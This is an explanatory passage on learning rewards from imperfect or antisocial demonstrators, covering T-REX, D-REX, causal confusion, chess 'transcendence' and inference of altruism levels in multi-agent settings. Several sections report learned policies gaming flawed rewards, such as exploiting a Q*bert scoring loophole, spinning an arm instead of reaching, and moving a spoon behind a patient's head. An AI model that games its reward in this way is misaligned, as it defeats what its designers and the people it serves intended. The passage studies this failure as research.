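In the main experiments, Brown, Goo and colleagues used programs whose training they had stopped early as demonstrators. They ranked 12 recordings per game by the true score. In a second version, they paid crowd workers to watch pairs of recordings and pick the better one. The table gives the scores in eight Atari video games.

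| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Crowd workers' accuracy | T-REX, crowd ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

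T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with the true ranking and in five with the crowd workers' ranking. These scores are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of three training runs.

The largest improvement, in Q*bert, is also the least convincing. The learned reward was poor at predicting the scores of games that scored higher than the demonstrations. The policy scored highly because it had found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. A high score is therefore not enough to show that the learner has inferred what the demonstrators were trying to do. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning ones.

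Brown and colleagues also used recordings of human beginners, still ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best beginner in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, scoring 20,000 against 4,210 in Video Pinball. But it scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best beginner scored 2,600, and 551 against 1,360 in Ms Pacman. Like Hero, these last two games involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several goals. *SPLASH!* (2025) suggests that T-REX struggles in long games partly because their different sections are hard to compare.

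Three simulated robots had to run forward as far as they could. The two-legged HalfCheetah learned to cover 46.9 units from its worst set of demonstrations, compared with 12.5 in the best demonstration. It crawled like its demonstrators, but faster, and fell well short of the 199 units covered by an agent trained on the true reward. The one-legged Hopper outperformed its demonstrations at all three levels of quality. The four-legged Ant covered only 7.3 units with the better of its two sets of demonstrations, while the best demonstration covered 54.6 and a cloning method covered 26.6.

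The recordings can be ranked without a judge. Brown, Goo and colleagues sorted the robot recordings by when the half-trained program had produced them, and most results were about as good as with the true ranking. A learner might therefore pick up a goal by watching a beginner improve, as long as the beginner does improve.

### Making the ranking with noise

Many collections of recordings are unranked, and if the recordings are about equally good, even a careful judge can't rank them. D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward EXtrapolation) generates its own ranked runs. It trains a clone of the demonstrators, runs it with a growing share of its actions replaced by random ones, and ranks noisier runs below cleaner ones. It then uses T-REX to learn a reward function from the ranked runs.

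For each Atari game, Brown, Goo and Niekum started with ten demonstrations and ran the clone 20 times at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100% random actions. For each robot, they used a single thousand-step demonstration. Anything that becomes rarer as the noise increases probably contributes to success, and anything that stays equally common probably doesn't matter. The method assumes the clone is better than random and that noise makes it worse. Both assumptions held on average in all nine tasks they tried.

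D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. HalfCheetah's total reward rose from 188 to 973, and the Beam Rider score from 2,216 to 7,220. The gains were smaller in Seaquest (about 11%) and Space Invaders (about 21%). The exception was Pong, where the policy scored −9.5 and the demonstrations averaged 3.7. In Q*bert, the policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. As with T-REX, the results come from the best of three training runs.

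In most games, staying alive longer also means scoring more, so D-REX might have learned only to survive. To check this, Brown and colleagues trained an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step. D-REX outperformed this agent in every game except Pong.

But noise disrupts a demonstrator's bad habits as well as good ones. A surly chef who stands in front of the pot on purpose will probably block it more often than one who moves at random. D-REX would then rank the recordings with the most blocking highest, and might learn to reward blocking. A person who ranked the recordings by helpfulness could avoid this, if some were more helpful than others.

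### When the learner must come out ahead

Brown, Goo and Niekum also proved a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrators. Let J* be the expected total reward of the best policy and J_D the average total of the demonstrations, both under the true reward. Theorem 1 in their paper guarantees that the learner does better than the demonstrations' average if

J* − J_D > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ).

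The left-hand side is how far the demonstrators fall short of optimal performance, which is also the most the learner can improve on them. If the demonstrators are nearly perfect, the learner has almost nothing to gain, and even small errors can make it perform worse than they do.

The reward error ‖ε‖∞ is the largest difference between the learned and true rewards in any state. If the learned reward is off by that amount at every step, the discounted errors add up to ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 arises because the learned reward may undervalue the best policy by this much and overvalue the learner's policy by the same amount.

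ε_Φ measures the mismatch in the states visited. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the pot or the number of dishes delivered, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. For each feature, take its discounted total under the best policy and under the learner's policy. ε_Φ is the largest difference between the two totals for any one feature. Since the weights are limited, the learner's policy can fall short of the best one by at most ε_Φ under the learned reward. Adding the allowance for reward error gives the most it can fall short under the true reward, and the theorem requires this to be less than the demonstrators' own shortfall.

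Suppose γ is 0.9, the best policy earns 8 and the demonstrators average 3, so the room for improvement is 5. If the learned reward is never off by more than 0.1, the error term is 2 × 0.1/0.1 = 2. With a mismatch of 1.5, the right-hand side is 3.5, which is less than 5, so the condition holds. The learner earns at least 8 − 3.5 = 4.5, which is more than the demonstrators' average.

If the reward error is 0.2 instead, the error term doubles to 4 and the right-hand side becomes 5.5. The theorem then guarantees only that the learner earns at least 2.5, which is less than the demonstrators' 3, so the learner may or may not beat them. The condition can also fail when the demonstrators are better. With the original reward error of 0.1, demonstrators who average 6 leave only 2 to gain, which is less than the right-hand side of 3.5.

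Nobody can check this condition without knowing the true reward, so it is mainly useful for showing what has to go right. Its most demanding part is that the reward error covers every state, including those that no recording contains. One badly overvalued state is enough to break the guarantee, and a planner that can reach such a state will steer toward it, which also tends to increase the mismatch.

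### Features that merely accompany success

In a narrow set of recordings, many things occur together. In a kitchen, for example, the cooks on the best shifts make the most deliveries, but they also spend the most time at the serving hatch. A reward for standing at the hatch may then rank the shifts as well as a reward for delivering. If the two always go together, neither training on more recordings of the same kind nor testing on unseen ones will reveal the mistake. But once a planner using the hatch reward finds that standing there with empty hands is easier than cooking, it will do that instead.

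This is a serious objection to any attempt to outperform the demonstrators by maximising a learned reward. The planner can improve on the recordings only by leaving them, and it then depends on the reward in states where no recording has tested it. In the D-REX experiments, the learned reward mostly gave higher totals to better runs, including runs better than the demonstrations. But those runs came from agents trained on the true reward, so their training gave them no reason to exploit the learned reward's mistakes.

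Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested the objection in three simulated tasks where a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. They took an expert policy, added noise at six levels from none to completely random, and labelled pairs of runs by their true reward. They trained a reward network on the pairs and then a policy on the learned reward. The table gives the accuracy for the largest training set (52,326 pairs from 324 runs), measured on pairs from 60 new runs.

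| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, 780 pairs | Success, 7,140 pairs | Success, 52,326 pairs | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards nearly always ranked better runs above worse ones, yet policies trained on them mostly failed. The training data included noise-free runs by the expert, so the policies could have succeeded without outperforming anyone. In all three tasks, the reward learned from the largest dataset gave a higher total to the failed policy than to the one trained on the true reward, so poor optimisation doesn't explain the failures either.

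In the feeding task, nearly every run brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. The two rewards agree while the spoon is in front of the face, but beyond the mouth the signed difference turns negative and keeps falling, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly more common in good states, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

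More data helped a lot with feeding but hardly at all with the other two tasks. Larger networks did not reliably help. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved reaching but did nothing for feeding, where the misleading input was one the task depends on. Scratching improved sharply once the network received a signal that directly indicated whether a scratch had taken place.

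Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the policy close to the training data by penalising departures from it, but the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. In another experiment, they repeatedly collected comparisons of the policy's latest runs and continued training on them. These comparisons should expose a robot that spins instead of reaching, but performance was still poor after 50 rounds. They call this test preliminary, so it is weak evidence against the method.

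Hiding a relevant input was especially harmful. In a version of the feeding task where the reward network received all the relevant inputs, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. When the network received no information about the food, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so its absence harmed reward learning rather than control of the arm.

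These results conflict less with T-REX's successes than they seem to. HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input. Tien and colleagues also found the learned HalfCheetah reward roughly correct with at least 7,140 pairs. Extrapolation seems to work when a single visible quantity separates good behavior from bad, both in the data and beyond it. Success at feeding a patient depends on several quantities, and being helpful in a kitchen probably does too.

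Cloned policies can also rely on cues that predict the demonstrator's actions but don't cause them. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a driving program whose input includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The program learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recordings well but is useless on the road. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in which a clone with access to the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better than one without it, yet had nearly twice as many collisions. They propose training policies that rely on different sets of inputs, then finding the right set by asking the expert about selected states or by trying the policies out. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the common case where a clone repeats the previous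 action, with a method that needs no new interaction with the environment.

### Imperfect demonstrators in recent work

Researchers still use T-REX and D-REX as starting points. *SPLASH!* is inspired by D-REX and uses it as a benchmark for long tasks against an opponent, the kind T-REX had difficulty with.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes a more cautious approach and returns to the feasible set. The designer limits how far from optimal the demonstrator may be, and the method considers every reward function consistent with that limit. For the novice who takes the long way round, a generous limit keeps the rewards under which the detour is a mistake, but it also admits more wrong rewards. Comparisons between recordings can help to exclude these. However, a comparison only excludes a reward that ranks the two recordings wrongly, so the hatch problem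 remains unless some recording shows a cook standing at the hatch without delivering.

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) trains robots without extrapolating a reward. It uses weighted cloning, which gives less weight to the parts of a demonstration that contain mistakes. The weights come from a model that uses demonstrators' retries to learn how valuable each situation is. The robot can then do what the demonstrators did with fewer mistakes, and it stays closer to their behaviour than a planner with an extrapolated reward would.

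*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) is a theoretical study of learners that must give a good answer but need not match how often the demonstrator gives each one. It shows that ordinary maximum-likelihood training can fail at this. The number of examples its own method needs grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate reward functions, and part of the analysis extends to demonstrators who are not always right.

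### Averaging out the teachers' mistakes

A clone can also outperform its demonstrators without a reward function if it learns from many who make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess. They trained transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, to continue the move lists of games from the online chess site Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models received no ratings or rules, and they played without seeing a board.

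A setting called the temperature controls how a trained model picks its moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move with the probability it has learned. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, well above anyone in their data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

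An example with two cooks shows why the temperature matters. Half of their orders are soups and half are salads, and each state offers five actions, one of which is right. One cook always makes soup correctly and guesses at random with salads, and the other does the reverse, so each is right 60% of the time. A perfect clone of their pooled recordings gives the right action a probability of (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 in every state, so at a temperature of 1 it is no better than either cook. But it gives each wrong action a probability of only 0.1, so if it always takes the most probable action, it is right every time.

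Zhang and colleagues proved for the general case that an exact clone, at a temperature of 1, earns the average of its teachers' rewards, which cannot exceed the best teacher's. Low temperatures turn the clone into a majority vote of its teachers, which can earn more than the best of them. They assumed that every teacher is equally likely to have supplied the answer for any given state, and that the clone is tested on the same kinds of states it was trained on.

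In the chess games, lowering the temperature to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonable moves but blunder at key moments, and that they don't all blunder in the same way.

The vote helps only if the players differ. Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found the least variety in the data that included players rated up to 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. The evidence is thin because it comes from three overlapping datasets and excludes most middle-game positions, which are too rare to measure. The third model might also have failed to improve because there is a limit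 to how well such a small network can play without a board.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the idea beyond removing errors. They distinguish skill denoising, the averaging seen in chess, from skill selection and skill generalisation. To study all three, they simulated experts who wrote training data from their own areas of knowledge. They identified several kinds of diversity in the data that help a model surpass its sources.

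Zhang and colleagues say their chess models show no sign of finding solutions that a human expert could not. A majority vote chooses among moves that players already make, and it makes play worse where most players share a fault. For example, if most of the surly chefs block the pot in some situation, a low-temperature clone will block it every time.

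## How can a person's own interests be told apart from concern for others?

To help the remaining chef, an agent that replaces a surly chef has to know what the remaining chef wants. But the chefs' behavior in the recordings reflects both their own wishes and their attitudes to one another. For example, a chef who never goes near the serving hatch may dislike delivering, or may be leaving the deliveries to a colleague who enjoys them.

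Villin and Dimitrakakis separate the two with a model that gives each agent an intrinsic reward function r_i, for what it wants for itself, and an altruism level λ_i, for the weight it puts on what the others want. In a group of n agents, agent i acts on the effective reward

R_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a_i) + λ_i/(n−1) × Σ r_k(s,a_k),

where a_i is agent i's own action and the sum runs over the other agents in the group. Dividing by n−1 turns the sum into an average, so a large group doesn't drown out the agent's own wishes.

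### The altruism scale

An agent with λ = 0 ignores the others' rewards. At λ = 1, it values their average reward as much as its own, so it will give up one unit of its own reward to raise their average by more than one. At λ = −1, it will give up one unit to lower their average by more than one.

If everyone in the group has λ = −1, the game is zero-sum, like chess. Each agent's intrinsic reward counts once in its own effective reward and −1/(n−1) times in that of each of the n−1 others, so the effective rewards add up to zero. If everyone has λ = n−1, each agent gives every other agent's intrinsic reward the same weight as its own. All agents then maximise the same sum, which makes the game fully cooperative. For two chefs this happens at λ = 1. For four chefs it takes λ = 3, because at λ = 1 each chef gives each of her three colleagues only a third of the weight she gives herself.

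The idea goes back to Jack Sawyer's 1966 altruism scale. As Villin and Dimitrakakis describe it, Sawyer treated altruism as the weight a person places on others' welfare relative to their own, ranging from antagonism through self-interest to concern.

Philosophers and scientists use the word "altruism" in many senses, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, some deny that any human behaviour is genuinely altruistic. The model doesn't depend on settling this, because a cook who helps out of affection and one who helps out of duty have the same λ if they act alike. But it does distinguish concern for a colleague from a liking for the helpful act itself, since a cook who simply enjoys handing over onions will also hand them to a colleague who has no use for them.

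### One onion, three explanations

Suppose a cook can pass her partner an onion or keep it. Passing it leaves her worse off by c and her partner better off by b. If β is 1 and later events don't matter, the softmax model gives the log-odds of passing (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that she passes it and the chance that she doesn't) as −c + λb. In the recordings, the log-odds are −1.5, so she passes the onion about 18% of the time. At least three explanations fit this value exactly.

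| Explanation | c | b | λ | Chance of passing if a designer sets λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | 1 | 2 | −0.25 | 0.73 |
| Selfishness | 1.5 | any | 0 | depends on b |
| Kindness to a partner who dislikes onions | 1 | −2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Recording the same choice again would only make the estimate of −1.5 more precise. The explanations make different predictions when a designer builds an assistant from them and asks it to be kind. With λ = 1, the log-odds of passing are −1 + 2 = 1 under the spite explanation and −1 − 2 = −3 under the kindness explanation.

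If the cook is spiteful but the designer believes she is kind, the assistant withholds the onion from a partner who wants it 95% of the time, compared with 82% for the cook herself. Asking for more kindness makes this worse, and at λ = 2 the assistant withholds the onion more than 99% of the time.

The designer overwrites the mistaken λ, so the harm here comes from the mistaken b that accompanies it. An assistant needs the right costs and benefits, and estimating λ matters mainly because an error in λ distorts them.

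Under the selfish explanation, the cook's actions don't reveal b, because she would act the same way whatever her partner wants. The observer has to watch the partner to find b. If he can fetch an onion for himself without giving anything up, he does so with log-odds b, which is 88% of the time if b = 2 and 12% if b = −2. If he fetches onions regularly, the observer can rule out the explanation that he dislikes them.

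This still leaves spite and selfishness, along with every other pair of values for which −c + 2λ = −1.5. Pairing the cook with a partner who gains 4 from an onion, instead of 2, separates them. A spiteful cook now passes with log-odds of −2, or 12% of the time, while a selfish one still passes 18% of the time. Dividing the change in log-odds by the change in benefit gives λ, which for the spiteful cook is −0.5/2 = −0.25.

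### What two groups reveal

In a whole kitchen, an onion pays off only some steps later, and each cook responds to what the others do. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the observed agents have reached a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent follows the softmax rule given the policies of the others. The equation for a single demonstrator's reward then gains a term for the colleagues:

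log π_i(a|s)/β = r_i(s,a) + λ_i/(n−1) × Σ r̄_k(s) + γE[V_i(s′)] − V_i(s).

r̄_k(s) is colleague k's expected immediate reward, averaged over k's possible actions. Because the cooks act simultaneously, this reward depends on the state but not on cook i's action. The benefit of passing an onion is included in the next term, E[V_i(s′)], because passing leads to states where the partner earns more.

This equilibrium is not always unique for given rewards, although Villin and Dimitrakakis describe it as unique. If two cooks each earn 1 for choosing the same side of an aisle, there is one equilibrium when β is at most 2 and three when it is larger. The inference can still work because it starts from the policies the cooks actually followed, but predicting how new partners will behave becomes harder.

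Their Proposition 1 covers the easier case in which the observer already knows every λ. Even then, potential shaping makes the intrinsic rewards ambiguous, as it does for a single agent.

As with a single demonstrator, a change of dynamics can help. Changing an agent's colleagues changes the dynamics it faces, because E[V_i(s′)] averages over what the colleagues do. Corollary 1 applies the rank condition for two environments to an agent observed in two groups, with the colleagues' policies built into the dynamics.

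If the condition holds and the agent is selfish, its reward is determined up to a constant. If the agent cares about others, positively or negatively, an unknown term remains that depends on the state but not on the agent's action. The equation contains only the sum of the agent's own reward and its colleagues' weighted rewards, so a preference for certain states can be attributed to either the agent or its colleagues without changing the sum. For example, if a cook weights a partner's reward by λ = 0.5, the cook acts the same whether a full pot gives the cook a reward of 1 and the partner nothing, or gives the cook nothing and the partner 2.

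By Corollary 2, watching the partners as well resolves this. If every agent appears in two groups and the rank condition holds for each of these pairs of groups, all the intrinsic rewards are determined up to constants. For example, three chefs who work in all three possible pairs each appear in two groups. Larger groups may not need many more combinations, since with n+1 agents in groups of n, three groups can be enough in the best case.

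The corollary has an unstated exception. Suppose that every cook has λ = −1 and that all of them would enjoy a clean kitchen equally. Whichever group a cook is in, the average enjoyment of the others cancels her own in her effective reward. None of the cooks then has a reason to clean, and no recording can show that they would all have liked it. An exact −1 is unlikely, but a shared wish affects behaviour only in proportion to 1 + λ, so at λ = −0.9 it shows at a tenth of its strength. Recordings of the most hostile groups can therefore miss the wishes that a helpful newcomer could most easily satisfy. The surly chefs, with λ between −0.25 and 0, are far from this point.

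### Why a wrong altruism level should show

Theorem 1 removes the assumption that the observer knows the altruism levels. It states that, under the same conditions on groups, the recordings determine every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, so not knowing the altruism levels would add no ambiguity.

In the proof, if the level proposed for agent i is off by δ, the right-hand side of the agent's equation gains an extra term, δ/(n−1) × Σ r̄_k(s). The predicted behaviour can stay the same only if something else offsets this term, and there are three candidates.

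The value function V_i cannot absorb the extra term, because the rank condition allows V_i to change only by a constant and the extra term depends on how well the colleagues are doing in each state.

Agent i's own reward could change instead, but it would have to change by the same amount in every group, whereas the extra term depends on who the colleagues are. In the onion example, suppose someone claims that the spiteful cook is selfish. To explain how she treats the partner who gains 2, they must raise her cost of passing an onion from 1 to 1.5. To explain how she treats the partner who gains 4, they must raise it to 2. The claim fails because her cost must be the same with both partners.

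The colleagues' rewards are the remaining candidate. The observer could double the cook's λ to −0.5 and halve her partner's benefit to 1 without changing her predicted behaviour. But the partner's behaviour also depends on that benefit. With a benefit of 1, he would be expected to fetch onions for himself 73% of the time, but he does so 88% of the time in the recordings.

The argument explains well why varied groups help, but it is not conclusive. It considers the three candidates separately and gives no support for its conclusion that no combination of them works either. It also relies on assumptions about the agents that may not hold in a real kitchen.

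### When a partner has little to gain

The proof contains no derivation of its claim that the colleagues' expected reward varies between states. If a colleague's expected reward is the same in every state, the extra term is a constant and the value function can absorb it. Concern for that colleague then doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, so λ can't be recovered from what the agent does.

A small variation is enough for the theorem because it assumes perfect knowledge of the policies, but it is not enough for an observer with limited recordings. Suppose the observer knows the cook's cost is 1.5 and wants to tell whether λ is 0 or −0.25. If the partner gains 2 from an onion, the log-odds under the two values differ by 0.5, and the observer needs about a hundred recorded choices to detect the difference at two standard errors. If the partner gains 0.02, the log-odds differ by 0.005, and the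 observer needs about a million choices.

In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) conclude that a driver's concern for others can be estimated only when the interaction has a real impact on the agents. In their simulated motorway merge, a self-driving car estimated how much another driver cared about the self-driving car's progress. The estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain while the cars were too far apart to affect each other. It quickly converged on the true value as the merging car ran out of lane, then drifted away again after the merge.

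Two partners may also be too similar for the second group to help. Partners with different rewards and policies can still expect the same reward. One who earns 1 from an action he takes half the time expects as much as one who earns 2 from a different action he takes a quarter of the time. The proof is therefore wrong that the agent's own reward could absorb the error only if its colleagues in the two groups had identical rewards and policies, which the rank condition forbids. An exact match in every state is very unlikely, but a near match is quite plausible among people with the same job. If both partners gain 2 from an onion, the recordings of both groups give the same equation, −c + 2λ = −1.5, and the second group adds no information.

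Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the rank condition is hard to verify with imperfect demonstrations, and that nobody can freely choose which agents are available. In practice, they estimate rewards from whatever groups they have and assume that more groups generally help.

### When the agents differ in consistency

Theorem 1 also assumes that β is the same for everyone and that the observer knows it. If β is the same for everyone but unknown, the recordings determine all rewards only up to a common scale factor. They still determine the altruism levels, because λ depends only on the relative sizes of rewards, which a common factor doesn't change.

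The problem is worse if some agents are more consistent than others. Suppose the partner has β = 2 and gains only 1 from an onion. He fetches onions with log-odds of 2, just like someone with β = 1 who gains 2. An observer who assumes β = 1 for both cooks mistakes the partner's consistency for a stronger desire and estimates his benefit at 2 instead of 1. The observer then infers that the cook's λ is −0.25 when it is really −0.5. The error arises because assuming a common β sets the scale for comparing one person's wishes with another's.

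Watching the cook in many situations with several partners could expose the error. She would seem to care less about the careful partner's wishes than about everyone else's, and a single λ wouldn't fit all her choices. But she might actually care less about him, and the observer would need other evidence to tell which explanation is right.

Extreme values of β make agents' wishes hard to infer, even when all agents share the same value. A nearly random cook reveals hardly anything about her wishes. A perfectly consistent cook never passes the onion under any of the three explanations, so the observer learns only that −c + λb is negative. Villin and Dimitrakakis found inference difficult at both extremes in their simulations.

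### When the agents misunderstand each other

In the model, agents know one another's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this assumption reasonable for people who are familiar with each other, and point out that behaviour would otherwise change as the agents learned more.

Suppose a kind cook, with λ = 0.25 and c = 1, wrongly believes that her partner dislikes onions. She acts as though b were −2, so she passes him the onions with log-odds of −1.5. The observer sees the partner fetching onions for himself and correctly concludes that b is 2. If the observer also knows her cost, only λ = −0.25 fits her behavior, so the observer mistakes her false belief for spite.

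Observing her with a second partner may replace this error with another. If she believes the same thing about a partner who gains 4, she passes to him 18% of the time as well. The observer sees that her behaviour doesn't depend on how much the partner gains, and infers that she is selfish with a cost of 1.5. An assistant that used this cost and was told to be kind would pass the onion to the original partner 62% of the time, compared with 73% under the correct cost. The difference is modest here because the observer learned what the partners want from their own behaviour, not hers.

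Once the cook discovers her mistake, she will pass the onion 38% of the time instead of 18%. This change would be a useful clue, but the model assigns each agent a single fixed policy per group, so it would blend her behavior from before and after the discovery. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest future work on learning from agents who are still learning.

### When concern depends on the partner

The model also gives each agent a single λ towards everyone else, although people commonly treat friends better than strangers. Suppose a cook with c = 1 has λ = 0.5 towards a friend and −0.5 towards a rival, both of whom gain 2 from an onion. She passes to the friend half the time and to the rival 12% of the time. With a single λ and equal benefits, the model must predict that she treats them the same. Its fit can improve if it assigns the rival a weaker desire for onions than his own behaviour suggests,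 which would make a future assistant less helpful to him.

Giving the cook a separate λ for each partner removes this misfit, but her two observed log-odds are then too few to determine the three unknowns, c and her two altruism levels. Her other choices can supply the missing information if the partners want different things, for instance if the friend gains from onions and the rival from clean plates. Villin and Dimitrakakis say that the assumption can be relaxed, but Theorem 1 does not cover that case.

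### Social value orientation

Psychologists often describe concern for others as an angle, called social value orientation. For two people, Schwarting and colleagues write the effective reward as

cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward.

A person at 0° is individualistic, and a person at 45° is prosocial and values both rewards equally. A person at −45° is competitive and tries to maximise their own reward minus the other person's. Dividing the formula by cos(φ) gives the model of Villin and Dimitrakakis with λ = tan(φ), so λ = 1 corresponds to 45° and the surliest chef's λ of −0.25 corresponds to about −14°.

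Unlike λ, the angle can represent complete disregard for oneself. At 90°, only the other person's reward counts, which would require an infinite λ. This rarely matters in practice. Villin and Dimitrakakis allow λ to go up to 5, or about 79°, and the driver in the simulated merge had an angle of 80°.

A bigger difference is that Schwarting and colleagues estimated the angle from how drivers moved. They used inverse reinforcement learning to learn reward functions from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101. For each candidate angle, they predicted how a driver would move if everyone responded optimally to everyone else, and favoured the angle whose prediction came closest to the driver's actual path. They also let the angle change from moment to moment.

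They tested the predictions on 92 merges, against a baseline that treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Compared with the baseline, error was about 5% lower when the model assumed that drivers respond to each other but are all selfish, 18% lower when it used the best fixed angle for each interaction, and 25% lower when it let the angle change. In one merge, the driver in the target lane seemed selfish at first, became more prosocial while dropping back to open a gap, and seemed selfish again once the other car was in.

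This could mean that people's concern for others changes within seconds, which a fixed λ couldn't express. But the angle may also reflect a driver's own interests. If the learned reward understates the fear of collisions, a driver who brakes because one looks likely will appear generous. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than those already in the lane. Merging drivers are about to run out of road, so they have more to lose by giving way, and that can look like a low regard for others, as it does with the onion. The angle helps predict what a driver will do, but this doesn't show that it has isolated the driver's attitude.

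Psychologists avoid this problem in the laboratory by stating the rewards. *Ring Measure of Social Values*, from the Canadian business school UBC Sauder, describes a test in which participants make 24 choices between amounts of money for themselves and for someone else. This is like telling the observer that c = 1 and b = 2, so that log-odds of −1.5 are consistent only with λ = −0.25. The method works as long as people value the money at roughly its face value.

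### Caring about who has more

Some economic models let the weight on another person's payoff depend on who is better off. In Charness and Rabin's 2002 model, the weight is ρ if the chooser is ahead and σ if she is behind, and it falls if the other person has misbehaved. Her own payoff gets the remaining weight, so a total weight w on the other person corresponds to λ = w/(1 − w). A cook with ρ = 0.4 and σ = 0.1 has λ = 0.67 towards a partner who is worse off and λ = 0.11 towards one who is better off. A single λ cannot represent this difference or the response to misbehaviour.

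Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a model in which people dislike inequality itself. If x_i is person i's payoff, her utility is

x_i − α_i/(n−1) × Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − μ_i/(n−1) × Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0),

with both sums running over the other people. The weight α_i measures how much she minds having less than others, and μ_i how much she minds having more. (Fehr and Schmidt call the latter β, which here already means consistency.) They assume that μ_i is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α_i, so falling behind hurts at least as much as being ahead.

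For two people, this too reduces to a λ that depends on who is ahead. A person who is behind acts with λ = −α/(1 + α), and a person who is ahead acts with λ = μ/(1 − μ). With α = 1/3 and μ = 0.2, a cook has λ = −0.25 towards a partner who is doing better than she is and λ = 0.25 towards one who is doing worse. If all the recordings come from shifts on which her partner did better, the observer cannot tell her from the spiteful cook and will wrongly predict that she would also mistreat a partner who is doing worse than she is.

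The ultimatum game shows how easily the two models can be confused. One player offers the other a share of a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Fehr and Schmidt report that most offers are between 40% and 50%, that hardly any are below 20%, and that people often reject low ones. As Collins notes in *Distribution*, a player who cares only about a fixed weighted sum of the payoffs will reject money only if one of the weights is negative. A spiteful player with λ = −0.25 rejects any share below 20%, and so does an inequity-averse player with α = 1/3. To tell them apart, the observer has to see the same player when they are ahead, because a spiteful player will still want to harm the other, while an inequity-averse one may be willing to share.

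Positive attitudes can also be ambiguous. Ackermann, Fleiss and Murphy (2013) distinguish people who want to maximise the sum of the payoffs from those who want to minimise the difference. If the options are 5 each, or 5 for themselves and 9 for the other person, people who maximise the sum choose the second and people who minimise the difference choose the first. Any positive λ favours the 9, so the model can explain the equal choice only as spite. The SVO slider, a newer questionnaire, has extra items to distinguish these two motives, according to UBC Sauder's *Social Value Orientation (SVO) Slider*.

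Inequity aversion would be hard to infer from recordings of a kitchen. Even in the best case, the recordings determine each cook's reward only up to a constant. Adding 10 to everything the partner earns doesn't change his behaviour, but it may put him ahead of the cook, and the model then predicts that she will treat him differently. Fehr and Schmidt don't face this problem, because in the experiments they analyse the payoffs are sums of money and every player knows how they are determined. The observer would also have to know whether the cooks compare what they earn at each step or over the whole shift. If they compare over the whole shift, the state has to include a running total for each cook. A single λ is much easier to infer because it requires neither a common zero point nor a running total, but for the same reason it can't represent envy.

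### Responding to how others behave

Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter but leave them out of their formula to keep it usable for larger groups. In *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, the weight on another person's payoff is an emotional state, θ, that depends partly on how that person has behaved. Gratitude makes the weight positive and resentment makes it negative.

A chef who blocks the pot only after her partner has blocked it might be friendly to anyone who is friendly to her. If all her recorded partners treated her badly, the recordings show only how she retaliates, and an observer who fits a single altruism parameter λ will describe her as spiteful. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest a future extension in which altruism depends on past states and actions. Learning that dependence would require recordings in which at least some of her partners treated her well.

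## Can a learner shown only antisocial behaviour be made altruistic?

The theorem on altruism levels assumes an observer who knows every agent's policy exactly. A real observer has only a limited number of recordings, and many explanations fit them about equally well. Villin and Dimitrakakis first presented two methods for weighing these explanations in a 2025 reinforcement learning workshop paper, *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*. They reworked the study for a peer-reviewed conference in May 2026, and only this later version tests whether recordings of antisocial chefs are enough to build a helpful one.

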